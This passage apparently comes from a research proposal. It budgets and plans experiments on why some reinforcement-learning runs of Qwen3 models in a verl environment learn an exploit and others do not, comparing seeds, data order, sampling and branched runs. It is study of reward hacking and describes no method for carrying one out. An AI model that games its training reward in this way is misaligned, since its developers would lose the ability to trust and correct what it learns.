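| Ordinary runs, every source different | 25 | 600 | $2,100 |
| Same-seed repeats | 25 | 600 | $2,100 |
| One source replaced (starting weights, order or sampling) | 75 | 1,800 | $6,200 |
| Branches from steps 50, 100 and 200 of four runs, ten copies each | 120 partial | 2,040 | $7,000 |
| First ten exploits removed, and the control arm | 46 | 1,104 | $3,800 |
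| Total | 291 | 6,144 | about $21,000 |

With 25 pairs per source, the study could usually distinguish a source that flips 10% of outcomes from one that flips 48%, the same rate as redrawing everything. It couldn't reliably rank two sources that flip 20% and 35%. Testing stale rollouts would require a separate, asynchronous version of the study.

The environment suits deterministic training because the model writes a single response to each problem, but it uses a modified, pinned copy of verl, so a researcher might have to add the deterministic mode by hand. This mode typically reduces verl's throughput by 10% to 30%, which would raise the cost of the 75 runs with one source replaced from $6,200 to between $6,900 and $8,800. The ordinary runs they are compared with would also need repeating in the same mode.

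A smaller model would need less compute. In Deng and colleagues' version of the environment, a run with Qwen3-0.6B took about 13 GPU-hours on older A100 GPUs, roughly a quarter of the time that Qwen3-4B took. The researcher would first have to find problems on which only some of the smaller model's runs learn the exploit.

The experiments in the first two rows of the table should be run first. Together they would cost about $4,100 and show whether the outcomes really split and how often runs with identical seeds produce different outcomes. That frequency determines whether the other experiments need deterministic software.
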